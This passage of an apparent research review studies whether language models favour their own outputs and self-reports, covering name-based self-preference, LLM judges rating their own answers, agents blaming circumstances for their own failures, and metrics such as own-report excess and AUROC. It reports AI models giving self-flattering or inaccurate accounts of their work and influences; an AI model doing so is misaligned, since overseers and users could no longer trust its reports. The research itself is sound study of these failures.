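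### Names and assigned identities

A model might also favour anything that carries its name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) tested eight models in 72 experiments. Most used a word-association task in which the model receives a list of positive words such as "peace" and negative words such as "war", and writes one of two model names after each. A model that prefers itself will put its own name after the positive words and the other model's name after the negative ones.

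On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 made the self-favouring choice for 87% to 98% of the words. But when the researchers used GPT-4o through its API for software developers, the figure was 51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini, no different from chance.

The likely reason was the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. On the website, the prompt apparently begins with a line identifying the model as ChatGPT. The programming interface adds no such line, and without one GPT-4o readily answered questions as though it were an old version of Claude. The researchers could therefore give a model any identity. The table shows how often each model's choices favoured its real name after a one-line statement of who it was.

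| Model and rival | Told its real identity | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, against Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, against Claude | 91% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against Claude | 90% | 12% |

The false identity reversed the preference in three of the four cases and left no significant preference in the fourth. When told that they were "Kingo", a language model the researchers had invented, models favoured Kingo and the invented company that had supposedly trained it.

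Mentioning ChatGPT was not enough to produce this effect, since the instruction "You are not ChatGPT" often increased the preference for the other model. Lehr and colleagues also tried to rule out role-playing by telling the models to be neutral and unbiased, which barely reduced the effect. This is weak evidence, because a model could keep playing a role while claiming to be fair. A better test replaced the names with words such as "me" and "not me" and gave the model no identity. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash still paired "me" with the good words. But a model could do this without any special attachment to itself. People associate themselves with good things, and a model could learn that association from their writing.

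How a model pairs words is weak evidence of how it would judge whether a statement is reliable. In later experiments, the models advised on what looked like real decisions. In one, they rated the safety of a medical chatbot on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o rated a GPT-based chatbot 0.15 points higher than a Gemini-based one when told it was ChatGPT, and 0.55 points lower when told it was Gemini. The models significantly favoured the identity that the researchers had assigned them in 20 of 24 comparisons, which involved the chatbot, security software and a job candidate who had praised one of the models. The exceptions all involved Gemini 2.0 Flash. When told its real identity, it rated a Claude-based chatbot as safer than a Gemini-based one.

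These results support a general preference for one's own name. They also suggest that the preference belongs to the character the model presents rather than to its weights, because the preference moved to the new name while the weights stayed the same. An experimenter who uses the programming interface and doesn't tell the model its name could therefore miss the preference altogether.

### Judges that are not told who wrote what

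Researchers increasingly use language models in place of human graders, and several studies have found that a model acting as a judge prefers its own output even when nobody tells it which output is its own. Lehr and colleagues mention two common explanations, which are that the judge may recognise its own writing or may find familiar text better. The preference may also be justified, because the judge's own output may really be better. To allow for this, some researchers count only cases in which the judge's answer was worse than the alternative, either because it was wrong or because independent judges preferred the other.

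Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this is still not enough. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. If it more or less guesses, it will pick its own wrong answer about half the time, and a researcher may mistake these guesses for favouritism.

Their control keeps the question and removes the self. They replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured the judge's vote again. If the judge favours itself, it should be more likely to vote for its own inferior answer than for the other model's. Some of the results differ greatly:

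| Judge and task | Average probability of a vote for its own inferior answer | Difference from another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, maths | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 39.1% | +6.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

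Across 37,448 pairs of answers, Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. The percentage is less dramatic than it sounds, because the original measure counts every vote a judge casts for its own inferior answer as self-preference. Even a judge that tossed a coin would score 50%.

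Larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference, and it was especially consistent among the Qwen2.5 models. Strong models make few mistakes, so some of these estimates rest on very little data. The maths figure for Qwen2.5 72B, for example, comes from 20 questions.

Naive realism, the tendency to believe whatever one already agrees with, could also play a part. A judge that made a particular mistake may find it convincing when rereading it, even if it has no preference for its own work. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the comparison using only responses from other models that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise. Agreement with the final answer therefore does not seem to explain all of the remaining preference, although the judge could still find its own way of reaching that answer more persuasive.

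### Labels that contradict the real author

A label can also change a text's score because of the named model's reputation. Saraf and colleagues (2025) asked three commercial models to judge blog posts labelled with the true author's name, a false one or no name. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in this study, the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, whichever model was judging. Claude therefore appeared to favour itself and Gemini to mark itself down, but both may only have been responding to each name's reputation for writing.

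Chae and colleagues removed both the names and the writing style. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the same pool of 200 sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. In each of 30 runs, a model chose the 20 sentences it considered most useful for a single story. The models then rated their own and one another's selections on four seven-point scales, including originality and coherence. No model had written any of the text, but the selections still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made one 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

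When the judges did not know who had made the selections, seven of the ten gave their own higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge severity, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores. An analysis that kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them also found no significant average effect, but the differences between judges were large, so some may favour their own work and others score it lower.

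In the second experiment, the researchers paired the judge's selections with selections by other models. The judge had rated the two selections in each pair almost equally when it did not know their source. It then rated each selection twice, once labelled as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half the labels were false.

| Who really made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
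|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average rating by about 0.43 points, while the real source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label. Compared with their ratings without labels, six judges rated selections higher when they were labelled as their own and lower when they were labelled as another's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease. Without the unlabelled ratings, researchers could not have distinguished these patterns and might have mistaken a penalty for others' selections for favouritism towards the judge's own.

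The second experiment found no source effect, but this is weak evidence that the judges do not favour their own unlabelled work. The researchers had matched the selections on the judge's own earlier ratings, which would have removed most of any preference the judge had shown without labels. Evidence on this point has to come from the first experiment. The label effect does not have this problem, because each comparison uses the same selection under two labels.

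The researchers then repeated the labelling experiment with full research proposals, after another model had rewritten them all in a similar style. The "own" label raised overall ratings by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and novelty ratings by 0.24, but lowered feasibility ratings by 0.12. Judging whether a self-report is reliable may be more like judging whether a plan is feasible than whether it is exciting, so even the direction of the label's effect on self-reports is uncertain.

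### Blaming circumstances or the agent

Models that imitate human writing may also reproduce the actor-observer asymmetry, in which people tend to blame circumstances for their own failures but blame other people for theirs. This asymmetry need not involve any view about how reliable introspection is. The same is true of the difference Pronin found in how students explained their own and a peer's future behaviour.

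Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, tested this with 200 accounts of failures by AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps). Either the agent or its circumstances could plausibly have caused each failure. For example, a program might have timed out because of a slow server or an error in the code. Each model judged every case twice, once as the agent reflecting on its own failure and once as an outside auditor, and had to choose between an internal and an external cause.

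In half the cases, an agent had been working for a human. Depending on the model, 5 to 29 of these 100 verdicts shifted in the human direction, meaning the model blamed circumstances when it took the agent's role and blamed the agent when it took the auditor's. Only 1 to 4 shifted the other way. In the other half, one agent had been carrying out another agent's plan, and 23 to 31 verdicts shifted in the human direction, while 3 to 10 shifted the other way. The reverse shifts roughly show how often a model changes its verdict for no particular reason, so the difference between the two directions measures the asymmetry better than the total does.

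GPT-5.1 had the smallest asymmetry in cases where the other party was human, with 5 verdicts shifting in the human direction and 1 in reverse. It blamed the agent from both points of view in 94 of these 100 cases, which left little room for an asymmetry to appear. This tendency to blame the agent could reflect training to accept responsibility in front of users. When the other party was also an agent, 23 verdicts shifted in the human direction and 3 in reverse.

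The models in the actor's role had not carried out these tasks. GPT-5.1 had written all 200 cases, and the system prompt assigned the role. Because only the role changed, the experiment isolates its effect, but it can't show how a model would explain a failure it had really caused. The cases also had no correct answer, so a shift in verdict shows that a model was inconsistent but not which verdict was mistaken.

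Li and colleagues partly filled that second gap with tasks in which a model answers a question from documents that a search has retrieved. A failure had an external cause if the search missed a necessary document, and an internal cause if everything necessary was there. Three open models judged the failures both as a defensive executor and as a critical observer. Switching roles changed 18% to 53% of their verdicts, and wherever the two verdicts differed, at least one was wrong. However, a model that has been asked to be defensive may just be following instructions, so these figures are weak evidence of how models behave when nobody tells them to defend themselves.

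Li and colleagues then trained a small model to state its first reaction, argue against it and settle on a conclusion the evidence supported. On questions about financial reports, the model blamed circumstances when it was the executor but blamed the agent when it was the observer in 5.4% of cases, compared with 13.5% to 24.8% for the three larger models. Training can apparently reduce the asymmetry, at least on tasks like those the model has practised.

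### Whether a stated label is enough

Telling a model who wrote something does have some effect. One line in the system prompt redirected the preferences that Lehr and colleagues measured, and two short phrases changed the ratings in Chae and colleagues' experiments. But a March 2026 study of self-attribution in language models found that a text's position in the conversation mattered more than its stated authorship.

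The two findings are compatible if both cues matter and position usually has the larger effect. The effect sizes roughly fit this. The label changed ratings by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, or about 7% of its range, while moving an answer from the user's message to the assistant's reply changed confidence by 16 to 27 points out of 100 in the open models. But the tasks were very different, and the second comparison also changed some of the wording. Also, nothing contradicted Chae and colleagues' labels, because the judge saw each selection in a fresh conversation. A label such as "another model wrote this" may have less effect when the text appears in the judge's own earlier reply.

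The experiment by Kumaran and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this. Their published prompt changes only the follow-up message, so the first answer apparently stayed in the assistant's turn even when that message attributed it to another model. The attribution still removed the bias completely. The warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown may have contributed, or models may more readily treat a bare "a" or "b" as another model's work than a longer answer. An experiment that varied the answer's position and stated authorship independently, without the warning, could distinguish between these explanations.

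When a model judges its own live report, that report normally appears in its earlier reply. If the model rates the report highly, it may be using what remains of its earlier activations, or it may trust whatever appears in the assistant's turn. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by putting another model's report there. Models sometimes accept planted text as their own. For example, the open models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested gave extra confidence to exam answers they had not chosen. But in Lindsey's experiments on concept injection, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word "bread" after an experimenter inserted it into its reply. That word was out of place in the conversation, whereas a wrong exam answer is usually plausible, so a planted report would need to resemble something the judge might have written.

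## How to tell overrating one's reports from knowing oneself

A model may rate its own self-reports highly because it is a lenient judge, because its reports are good, or because it favours them. It may also be better than other judges at telling which of its reports are correct. Two measures separate these possibilities. The own-report excess, s, measures how much the model favours its own reports, and discrimination measures how well it can tell which of them are correct.

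### The rating table and the own-report excess

Psychologists met the same problem when they studied people who think too well of themselves. Kwan, Diaz and colleagues (2011), in *Self as the Target and the Perceiver*, describe two research traditions. One compares how people rate themselves with how they rate others, and the other with how others rate them. The two can contradict each other. In an invented example, Avani auditions for a singing group with three friends. She says that she was terrible and that her friends were much worse, but the panel gives her 10 out of 10. Her view of herself is too high compared with her ratings of her friends, but too low compared with the panel's rating.

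Comparing Avani's rating of herself with her ratings of her friends ignores the fact that she really did sing better than they did. Comparing it with other people's ratings of her ignores the fact that she is harsh about everyone. Kwan and colleagues therefore divide a self-rating into three parts: how the person rates people in general, how others rate that person, and what remains. Only this third part shows a bias towards oneself.

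The same division works for language models. Suppose that each model judges the same reports by every model, and states the probability that each report is correct. Let Rᵢⱼ be the average probability that judge i gives to reports by source j. Then

Rᵢⱼ = m + aᵢ + bⱼ, plus s when i = j.

Here m is a common baseline, aᵢ is the leniency of judge i, and bⱼ is the general standing of source j's reports. With two models, adding the two ratings of own reports and subtracting the other two cancels everything except 2s, so

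s = (R₁₁ + R₂₂ − R₁₂ − R₂₁) / 2.

For example, two models might give these average ratings:

| Judge | Model 1's reports | Model 2's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | .80 | .60 |
| Model 2 | .65 | .75 |

The excess, s, is (.80 + .75 − .60 − .65) / 2 = .15, or 15 percentage points. Model 1 rates its own reports 20 points above Model 2's, but 5 of those points reflect the higher average rating the two models give Model 1's reports. Model 2 rates its own reports only 10 points above Model 1's because its reports have the lower average rating. If Model 2 became more lenient and added 10 points to both its ratings, s would stay the same.

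Chae and colleagues estimated this quantity for ten judges at once, using a regression with separate terms for the judge, the source and the individual selection. Without those terms, a model that made poor selections could seem biased against itself just because it scored them low, as most other judges did.

### Why self-knowledge cannot justify a positive excess

A judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the reports are correct. Of the reports that it rates at 70%, for example, 70% are correct. Such a judge's average rating must equal the share of reports that are correct, and the proof takes three steps:

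1. Sort the reports into groups that received the same rating. If n reports received the rating p, their ratings add up to n × p.
2. Because the judge is calibrated, n × p of those reports are correct. In each group, the sum of the ratings equals the number of correct reports.
3. Add up the groups and divide by the total number of reports. The average rating equals the share correct.

The proof holds however much the judge knows. Suppose 60% of a source's reports are correct. A judge that knows everything assigns 100% confidence to the correct reports and 0% to the rest, which averages 60%. A judge that knows only the source's track record assigns 60% to every report, so its average is the same.

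Suppose both models are calibrated on each source's reports. Then R₁₁ and R₂₁ both equal the share of Model 1's reports that are correct, and R₁₂ and R₂₂ both equal the share of Model 2's, so the formula gives s = 0. Privileged access, however good, therefore can't justify a positive s. It should instead help the judge tell its own correct reports from its incorrect ones.

In a small sample the match is only approximate. If a source is usually right 60% of the time but happens to be right in 65 of 100 sampled reports, a judge with privileged access may average close to 65% while an outsider stays at 60%. Bad luck will lower the first judge's average just as often, so chance makes s less precise but doesn't bias it.

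### Overrating oneself or underrating others

A positive s shows that judges treat their own reports and other models' reports differently, but not which they misjudge. To find out, an experimenter has to compare the ratings with how often the reports were correct. The table uses the ratings from the example above to show each judge's error, in percentage points, under two assumptions about the reports' actual accuracy.

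| Judge and reports | Average rating | Error if 65% of Model 1's and 60% of Model 2's are correct | Error if 80% of Model 1's and 75% of Model 2's are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 on its own | .80 | +15 | 0 |
| Model 1 on Model 2's | .60 | 0 | −15 |
| Model 2 on Model 1's | .65 | 0 | −15 |
| Model 2 on its own | .75 | +15 | 0 |

In the first case, both models overrate themselves and judge each other correctly. In the second, both know their own reliability but underrate each other. In both cases s is .15, because a source's accuracy is the same whoever judges it and so cancels out of the formula. Either error could produce differential valuation, but the two need different remedies. Overrating is the greater risk for a user who relies on a model's account of itself, while underrating is the greater risk for a developer who uses one model to check another.

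Essays and summaries have no such test of correctness, so researchers need a substitute. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used ratings by trained people. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then judged all the answers on six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness. A regression measured how much higher each model rated its own answers than other models' answers that people had rated equally. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers by this standard, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. These rating differences were small, but the best models also differed little in quality.

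The human ratings could be mistaken or could reflect different tastes, such as a preference for shorter answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that their method might then report a bias that doesn't exist or miss a real one. Self-reports about a hint's effect allow a firmer standard because an experimenter can check them directly.

### Measuring discrimination

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen correct report above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 1 if the judge always rates correct reports above incorrect ones, and .50 if its ratings are unrelated to correctness.

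Suppose two judges rate how likely each of the same 100 reports is to be correct, and 60 are correct. The careful judge gives .90 to 50 reports, of which 45 are correct, and .30 to the other 50, of which 15 are correct. The generous judge gives .80 to all 100.

There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 ways to pair a correct report with an incorrect one. The table shows how the careful judge rates these pairs.

| Correct report's rating | Incorrect report's rating | Pairs | Credit |
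|---|---|---|---|
| .90 | .30 | 45 × 35 = 1,575 | 1,575 |
| .90 | .90 | 45 × 5 = 225 | 112.5 |
| .30 | .30 | 15 × 35 = 525 | 262.5 |
| .30 | .90 | 15 × 5 = 75 | 0 |

Dividing the total credit of 1,950 by 2,400 gives an AUROC of .81. The careful judge's average rating is .60, which equals the share correct. The generous judge gives both items in every pair the same rating, so its AUROC is .50, and its average rating is 20 points too high.

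A judge can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine someone who gets 60% of a quiz right, rates every correct answer at 90% and rates every error at 80%. She is badly overconfident, but her ratings separate right from wrong perfectly, so her AUROC is 1. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, gives the reverse case, a model that states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to believe. *Measuring metacognitive performance* notes that the AUROC is insensitive to whether a judge generally prefers high or low ratings, since adding 5 points to every rating leaves the order of the reports unchanged.

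The example also shows why s has to include both correct and incorrect reports. The careful judge gives the 60 correct reports an average of .75 and the 40 incorrect ones an average of about .38. A calibrated outsider who knows only the track record gives both groups .60. Suppose the careful judge wrote the reports. A researcher who looked only at the correct ones would find that the judge rates them 15 points higher than the outsider does, and might call this favouritism. The same researcher would find that the judge rates the incorrect ones about 22 points lower. Over all 100 reports, the average difference is zero.

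A similar problem arises when a judge votes between its own answer and another model's. Roytburg and colleagues divide the net bias in such votes into unearned credit and unrecognised merit. Unearned credit is the share of all votes where the judge picks its own answer though it is worse, and unrecognised merit is the share where it picks the other answer though its own is better. Suppose a judge has the better answer 60% of the time, and votes for itself in 80% of those cases and 30% of the others. Unearned credit is .40 × .30 = .12 and unrecognised merit is .60 × .20 = .12, so the net bias, which is the difference between them, is zero. A judge with imperfect knowledge will always give itself some unearned credit, so unearned credit alone doesn't show that it favours itself.

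### Comparing judges on the same reports

A test for self-knowledge should check whether a model is better than other judges at telling its own accurate reports from its inaccurate ones. The judges all assess the same reports, so the difficulty is equal. If the test instead compared how well one judge assesses its own reports and another model's, the judge might do better on its own just because their mistakes are more obvious.

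Even then, one judge may simply be better than the other. The table gives AUROCs for two models that differ in this way.

| Judge | Model 1's reports | Model 2's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | .85 | .80 |
| Model 2 | .75 | .70 |

Model 1 judges both its own reports and Model 2's reports better than Model 2 does, by .10 in each case, so its advantage on its own reports doesn't show self-knowledge. Using AUROCs instead of average ratings in the formula for s removes the judge's general ability: (.85 + .70 − .80 − .75) / 2 = 0. This discrimination advantage is positive only if models judge their own reports better than expected from their general ability and the difficulty of the reports.

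*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found a pattern like the one in the table. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions were correct. Qwen predicted both its own and Llama's correctness better than Llama did, and neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. Researchers who tested only Qwen's answers could have mistaken its greater ability for self-knowledge.

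The excess and the discrimination advantage can occur in four combinations:

| Own-report excess (s) | Discrimination advantage | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | None | The model trusts its own reports more without knowing more about them, as in the introspection illusion |
| Positive | Positive | The model knows more about its own reports, but the extra trust is still unjustified |
| Zero | Positive | The model has useful self-knowledge and no illusion |
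| Zero | None | The model judges its own reports as it would judge anyone's |

The second row is the easiest to misread. A model with real self-knowledge could cite its better discrimination to justify its higher ratings, but it would be wrong by the calibration argument. A negative s can also occur with or without an advantage. For example, a model trained to doubt its introspection might rate all its reports 10 points lower and still rank them more accurately than any outsider.

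The ratings can be inaccurate even if there is a zero in the first column. If both judges overrate every report by 20 points, s is zero, and only a comparison with the actual accuracy will reveal the error. A positive s isn't specific to introspection if it is just as large for arithmetic.

### Separating the label from the author

When every report carries a true label, s combines the effect of having written a report with the effect of being told so. An experimenter can separate the two by giving each report a true label in one trial and a false one in another, then fitting a regression:

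rating = c + A × (the judge wrote it) + L × (the label says the judge wrote it) + I × (both).

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. c is the average rating of reports that another model wrote and that are labeled as another model's. A is the effect of real authorship, L is the effect of the label, and I is the interaction, which measures how much the label's effect changes when the label is true.

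The average scores that Chae and colleagues found for selections of story material give c = 4.48, L = 0.43, A = 0.02 and I = −0.01. If the researchers had used only true labels, they would have seen a difference of 0.44 points and could not have known that nearly all of it came from the label.

For self-reports, a large L would suggest that the judge responds to being told that a report is its own. A large A would suggest that it recognises its own style, finds its own reasoning persuasive, or has information about the reports that others lack. A positive I would mean that the "own" label raises ratings more when it is true, which could happen if the judge notices that a false label doesn't fit the text.

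The regression also needs a term for each judge's leniency and a term for how highly each source's reports are rated overall. Otherwise A will include the quality of the judge's own reports, and a model that makes good reports will seem to favour itself. Adding a term for each individual report makes the estimate of L more precise, because the regression then compares the same report under two labels.

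The AUROC is worth calculating separately for each combination of label and author. A label that raises every rating by 10 points can't help the judge distinguish correct reports from incorrect ones. If a judge makes this distinction better for its own reports, and still does when the label names another model, the advantage must come from something other than the label.

### When meta-d′ is useful

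Comparing AUROCs works when two judges rate the same reports. It works less well when two models each judge their own reports, because the models may differ in how often they are right. In general, the better people do at a task, the more easily they can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In an extreme case described by Fleming and Lau, someone who guesses on every trial of a two-choice task gets half of them right by luck, and no insight could tell her which half.

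Psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d′. It builds on d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well someone distinguishes two kinds of case:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Suppose a model reports whether a hint changed its answer. The hit rate is the share of changed answers that it reports as changed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unchanged answers that it reports as changed. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give z values of about 1 and −1, so d′, the difference between them, is about 2.

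Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. If the ratio of meta-d′ to the model's real d′ is 1, the model lost none of the available evidence between making its report and rating it. If its real d′ is 2 and its meta-d′ is 1.4, the ratio is .70, and the model lost 30% of that evidence.

Servajean and Servajean (2026) show in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that the correction can reverse a conclusion. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three two-choice tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC when judging whether sentences were positive or negative than Mistral had when judging speech or writing, but Mistral had the higher ratio of meta-d′ to d′. DeepSeek's higher AUROC came from an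 easier task, and Mistral made better use of the evidence it had. Across all models and tasks, AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of .9.

The correction suits reports with two possible answers, such as "changed" and "unchanged", but not open-ended reports such as "I chose this flat because of the price", which have no pair of options for calculating d′. Cacioli warns that applying the formula to such data anyway gives a ratio close to 1, however much insight the model has. The correction also doesn't suit an outside judge, which rates a report about a choice it didn't make.

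For open-ended answers, Cacioli uses information theory to measure how much of the uncertainty about correctness the ratings remove. In the example of 100 reports, the careful judge's ratings remove about 30% of the uncertainty, and the generous judge's remove none. When four open models answered trivia questions, their confidence, taken from the probabilities they gave to their own words, removed between 15% and 30%. Gemma-2, the most accurate of the four, had the least informative confidence. Chance patterns inflate this measure in small samples, so Cacioli recalculates it with the ratings shuffled at random and subtracts the result.

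### What the measures assume

Ratings must be probabilities to be compared with accuracy. Ratings on a seven-point scale can show that a judge rates its own reports higher than others' reports, but not whether a 5 is too high. When asked for probabilities, however, models tend to give round numbers. Cacioli cites a study in which three values made up more than 78% of the confidence ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. The resulting ties can hide a judge's ability to tell correct reports from incorrect ones. An experimenter can reduce the ties by averaging several ratings of each report, or by using the probabilities that the model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect".

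Every judge must also rate the same reports. If Model 1 rates 100 of its own easy reports and Model 2 rates 100 of Model 1's difficult ones, their average ratings should differ even if both are perfectly calibrated, and s will include the difference.

Mistakes in deciding which reports are correct affect s less, because its formula doesn't use the reports' accuracy, but they can distort the other measures. Cacioli's automatic scorer missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mainly because it didn't recognise right answers inside longer sentences. After Cacioli corrected the scores, Mistral fell from first to third of the four models in how informative its confidence was. With self-reports, a scorer that missed one model's correct reports because they were wordy would make that model appear to overrate itself.

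The formula also makes a less obvious assumption, that judges respond equally to differences in accuracy between sources. Suppose 80% of Model 1's reports and 60% of Model 2's are correct. Model 1 rates them .80 and .60 accordingly. Model 2 can't tell which source is better and rates every report .70, which is calibrated for the mixture of reports but not for either source. The formula gives s = .10, although neither model favours itself. If Model 2 instead gives the accurate ratings and Model 1 rates everything .70, s is −.10. The problem disappears if the experimenter selects reports so that both sources are correct equally often. Spiliopoulou and colleagues handle it by estimating how strongly each judge's ratings follow the reference scores.

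Finally, the formula assumes that no judge favors any source except itself. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that Claude and GPT models overrated answers from other models of the same family, while Llama and Mistral models did not. If two related models each overrate their own reports by 15 points and each other's by 10, s will be only .05.

Similar models may also make the same mistakes, which can hide self-knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether that model would answer a question correctly. Classifiers that used a different model's activations did as well on mathematics and, for two of the three models, about as well on factual questions. Models often get the same questions right, so one model's difficulties are a good guide to the other's. A model's knowledge of its own weaknesses can help only on questions that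 one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

Mistakes can also look like an illusion through naive realism, because no other model shares all of a judge's errors. With two unrelated models, this would make s positive even if knowing who wrote the reports affected neither model's judgments.

Adding a third model helps with several of these problems. With two models, s is an average, and the same value of .15 could mean that each model overrates itself by 15 points relative to the other or that one does so by 30 and the other not at all. A third judge supplies an outside view of how the two sources compare:

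| Third judge's ratings of Models 1 and 2 | Expected rating of own reports, Model 1 | Excess, Model 1 | Expected rating of own reports, Model 2 | Excess, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .70 and .65 | .60 + .05 = .65 | .15 | .65 − .05 = .60 | .15 |
| .60 and .70 | .60 − .10 = .50 | .30 | .65 + .10 = .75 | 0 |

In the first row, the third judge puts Model 1's reports 5 points above Model 2's. Model 1 gave Model 2's reports .60, so without favouritism it should give its own .65, but it gave them .80. The third judge must be unrelated to both models to be neutral. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used this safeguard. It tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helped other models predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The predicting models came from outside both families, so neither explanation benefited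 from a familiar style. The models' own explanations helped more in every family tested, which is evidence of some self-knowledge.

A judge may overrate its own reports because they are its own or because it resembles the model that wrote them. To separate these effects, the test should include models closely related to the judge as well as unrelated ones. If a judge overrates its own reports by 15 points and a closely related model's by 12, ownership can explain at most about 3 of the 15 points. It may explain none of them, because the related model isn't identical to the judge, so the extra 3 points could also come from resemblance.

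## An experiment on own and others' self-reports

This proposed experiment would collect the ratings needed to measure the own-report excess and discrimination. The ratings in the examples are invented. The experiment tests the prediction that a language model will rate a self-report as more likely to be correct when it believes it made the report itself, even though its own reports are correct no more often than other systems' reports. This difference in ratings should also be larger for self-reports than for other kinds of text.

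### Reports whose truth can be checked

The experiment needs self-reports that an experimenter can check. Three kinds are suitable:

| What the report is about | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| What swayed an answer | "The colleague's remark made me much more likely to choose C" | Ask the question many times with and without the remark |
| A change to the activations | "Someone injected a concept, and it was dust" | Look up what the experimenter injected, if anything |
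| How the model weighs options | "Noise matters more than price when I choose a washing machine for this character" | Estimate the weights from the model's choices |

For the first kind, one rerun isn't enough, because a model's responses are usually partly random. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They counted a claim that an edit would change a behaviour as true when the edit made the behaviour at least 50 percentage points more or less common, and as false when the shift was no larger than 15 points. They left out the cases in between, which is sensible because the difference between two rates, each based on 30 responses, has a standard error of up to 13 points. The reports should also be about rates ("much more likely"), since the model might have given any single answer anyway.

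Researchers can check a model's individual answers for bias by rerunning it without the biasing information. A student who has seen her bad mark can't rate the test again as if she hadn't seen it, so psychologists have to compare groups and can't tell whether the mark changed her own rating. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1 65 decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision had eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, and a ninth that mentioned neither. The difference between a model's answers to one of the eight and to the ninth is the effect of mentioning that race and gender. Christian and Mazor compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of sampled replies, so random word choice didn't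 affect the result.

Models are also often wrong about what they would have decided. When Christian and Mazor told the models to answer as they would have without knowing the person's race and gender, their answers moved further from those they actually gave when that information was withheld. The average gap, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of "yes"), rose from 1.3 to 5.5 for Qwen and from 3.9 to 9.2 for GPT-4.1. An experimenter should therefore be able to find false reports about influence easily.

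The second kind of report requires open models, because outsiders can't change the activations of commercial ones. Even the best models in Lindsey's experiments missed most injected concepts, so most of the false reports will be denials. The experimenter can also get false claims of injection by adding the obsessive prompts from *Can LLMs Introspect?*, which open models often mistook for injections.

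*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on reports of this kind alone. It asked eight open models about interventions in their own computation, and only two had confidence that predicted whether their reports were correct. The share of replies that could not be scored was 11.1% after a sham intervention and 14.4% after a real one. The experimenter should record such replies as an outcome, because discarding them would disproportionately remove trials in which the intervention had disturbed the model.

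### Giving a model preferences to report

The third kind of report uses the task that Atkinson and colleagues gave their models, in which a model learns a character's preferences from choices alone. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) introduced this task in *Self-Interpretability*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each of 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. They then used 50 new choices for each character to estimate the preference weights the models had actually learned.

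GPT-4o learned the intended weights well (a correlation of .84), and its reports correlated .54 with the weights it used. Before fine-tuning, its reports correlated only .10 with those weights, so common sense about what people want in a condo explains little of the accuracy. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the model on correct reports for half the characters, and the correlation for the other half rose to .74. GPT-4o mini gave similar results. The training also improved GPT-4o's reports about preferences that nobody had instilled, from .46 to .71.

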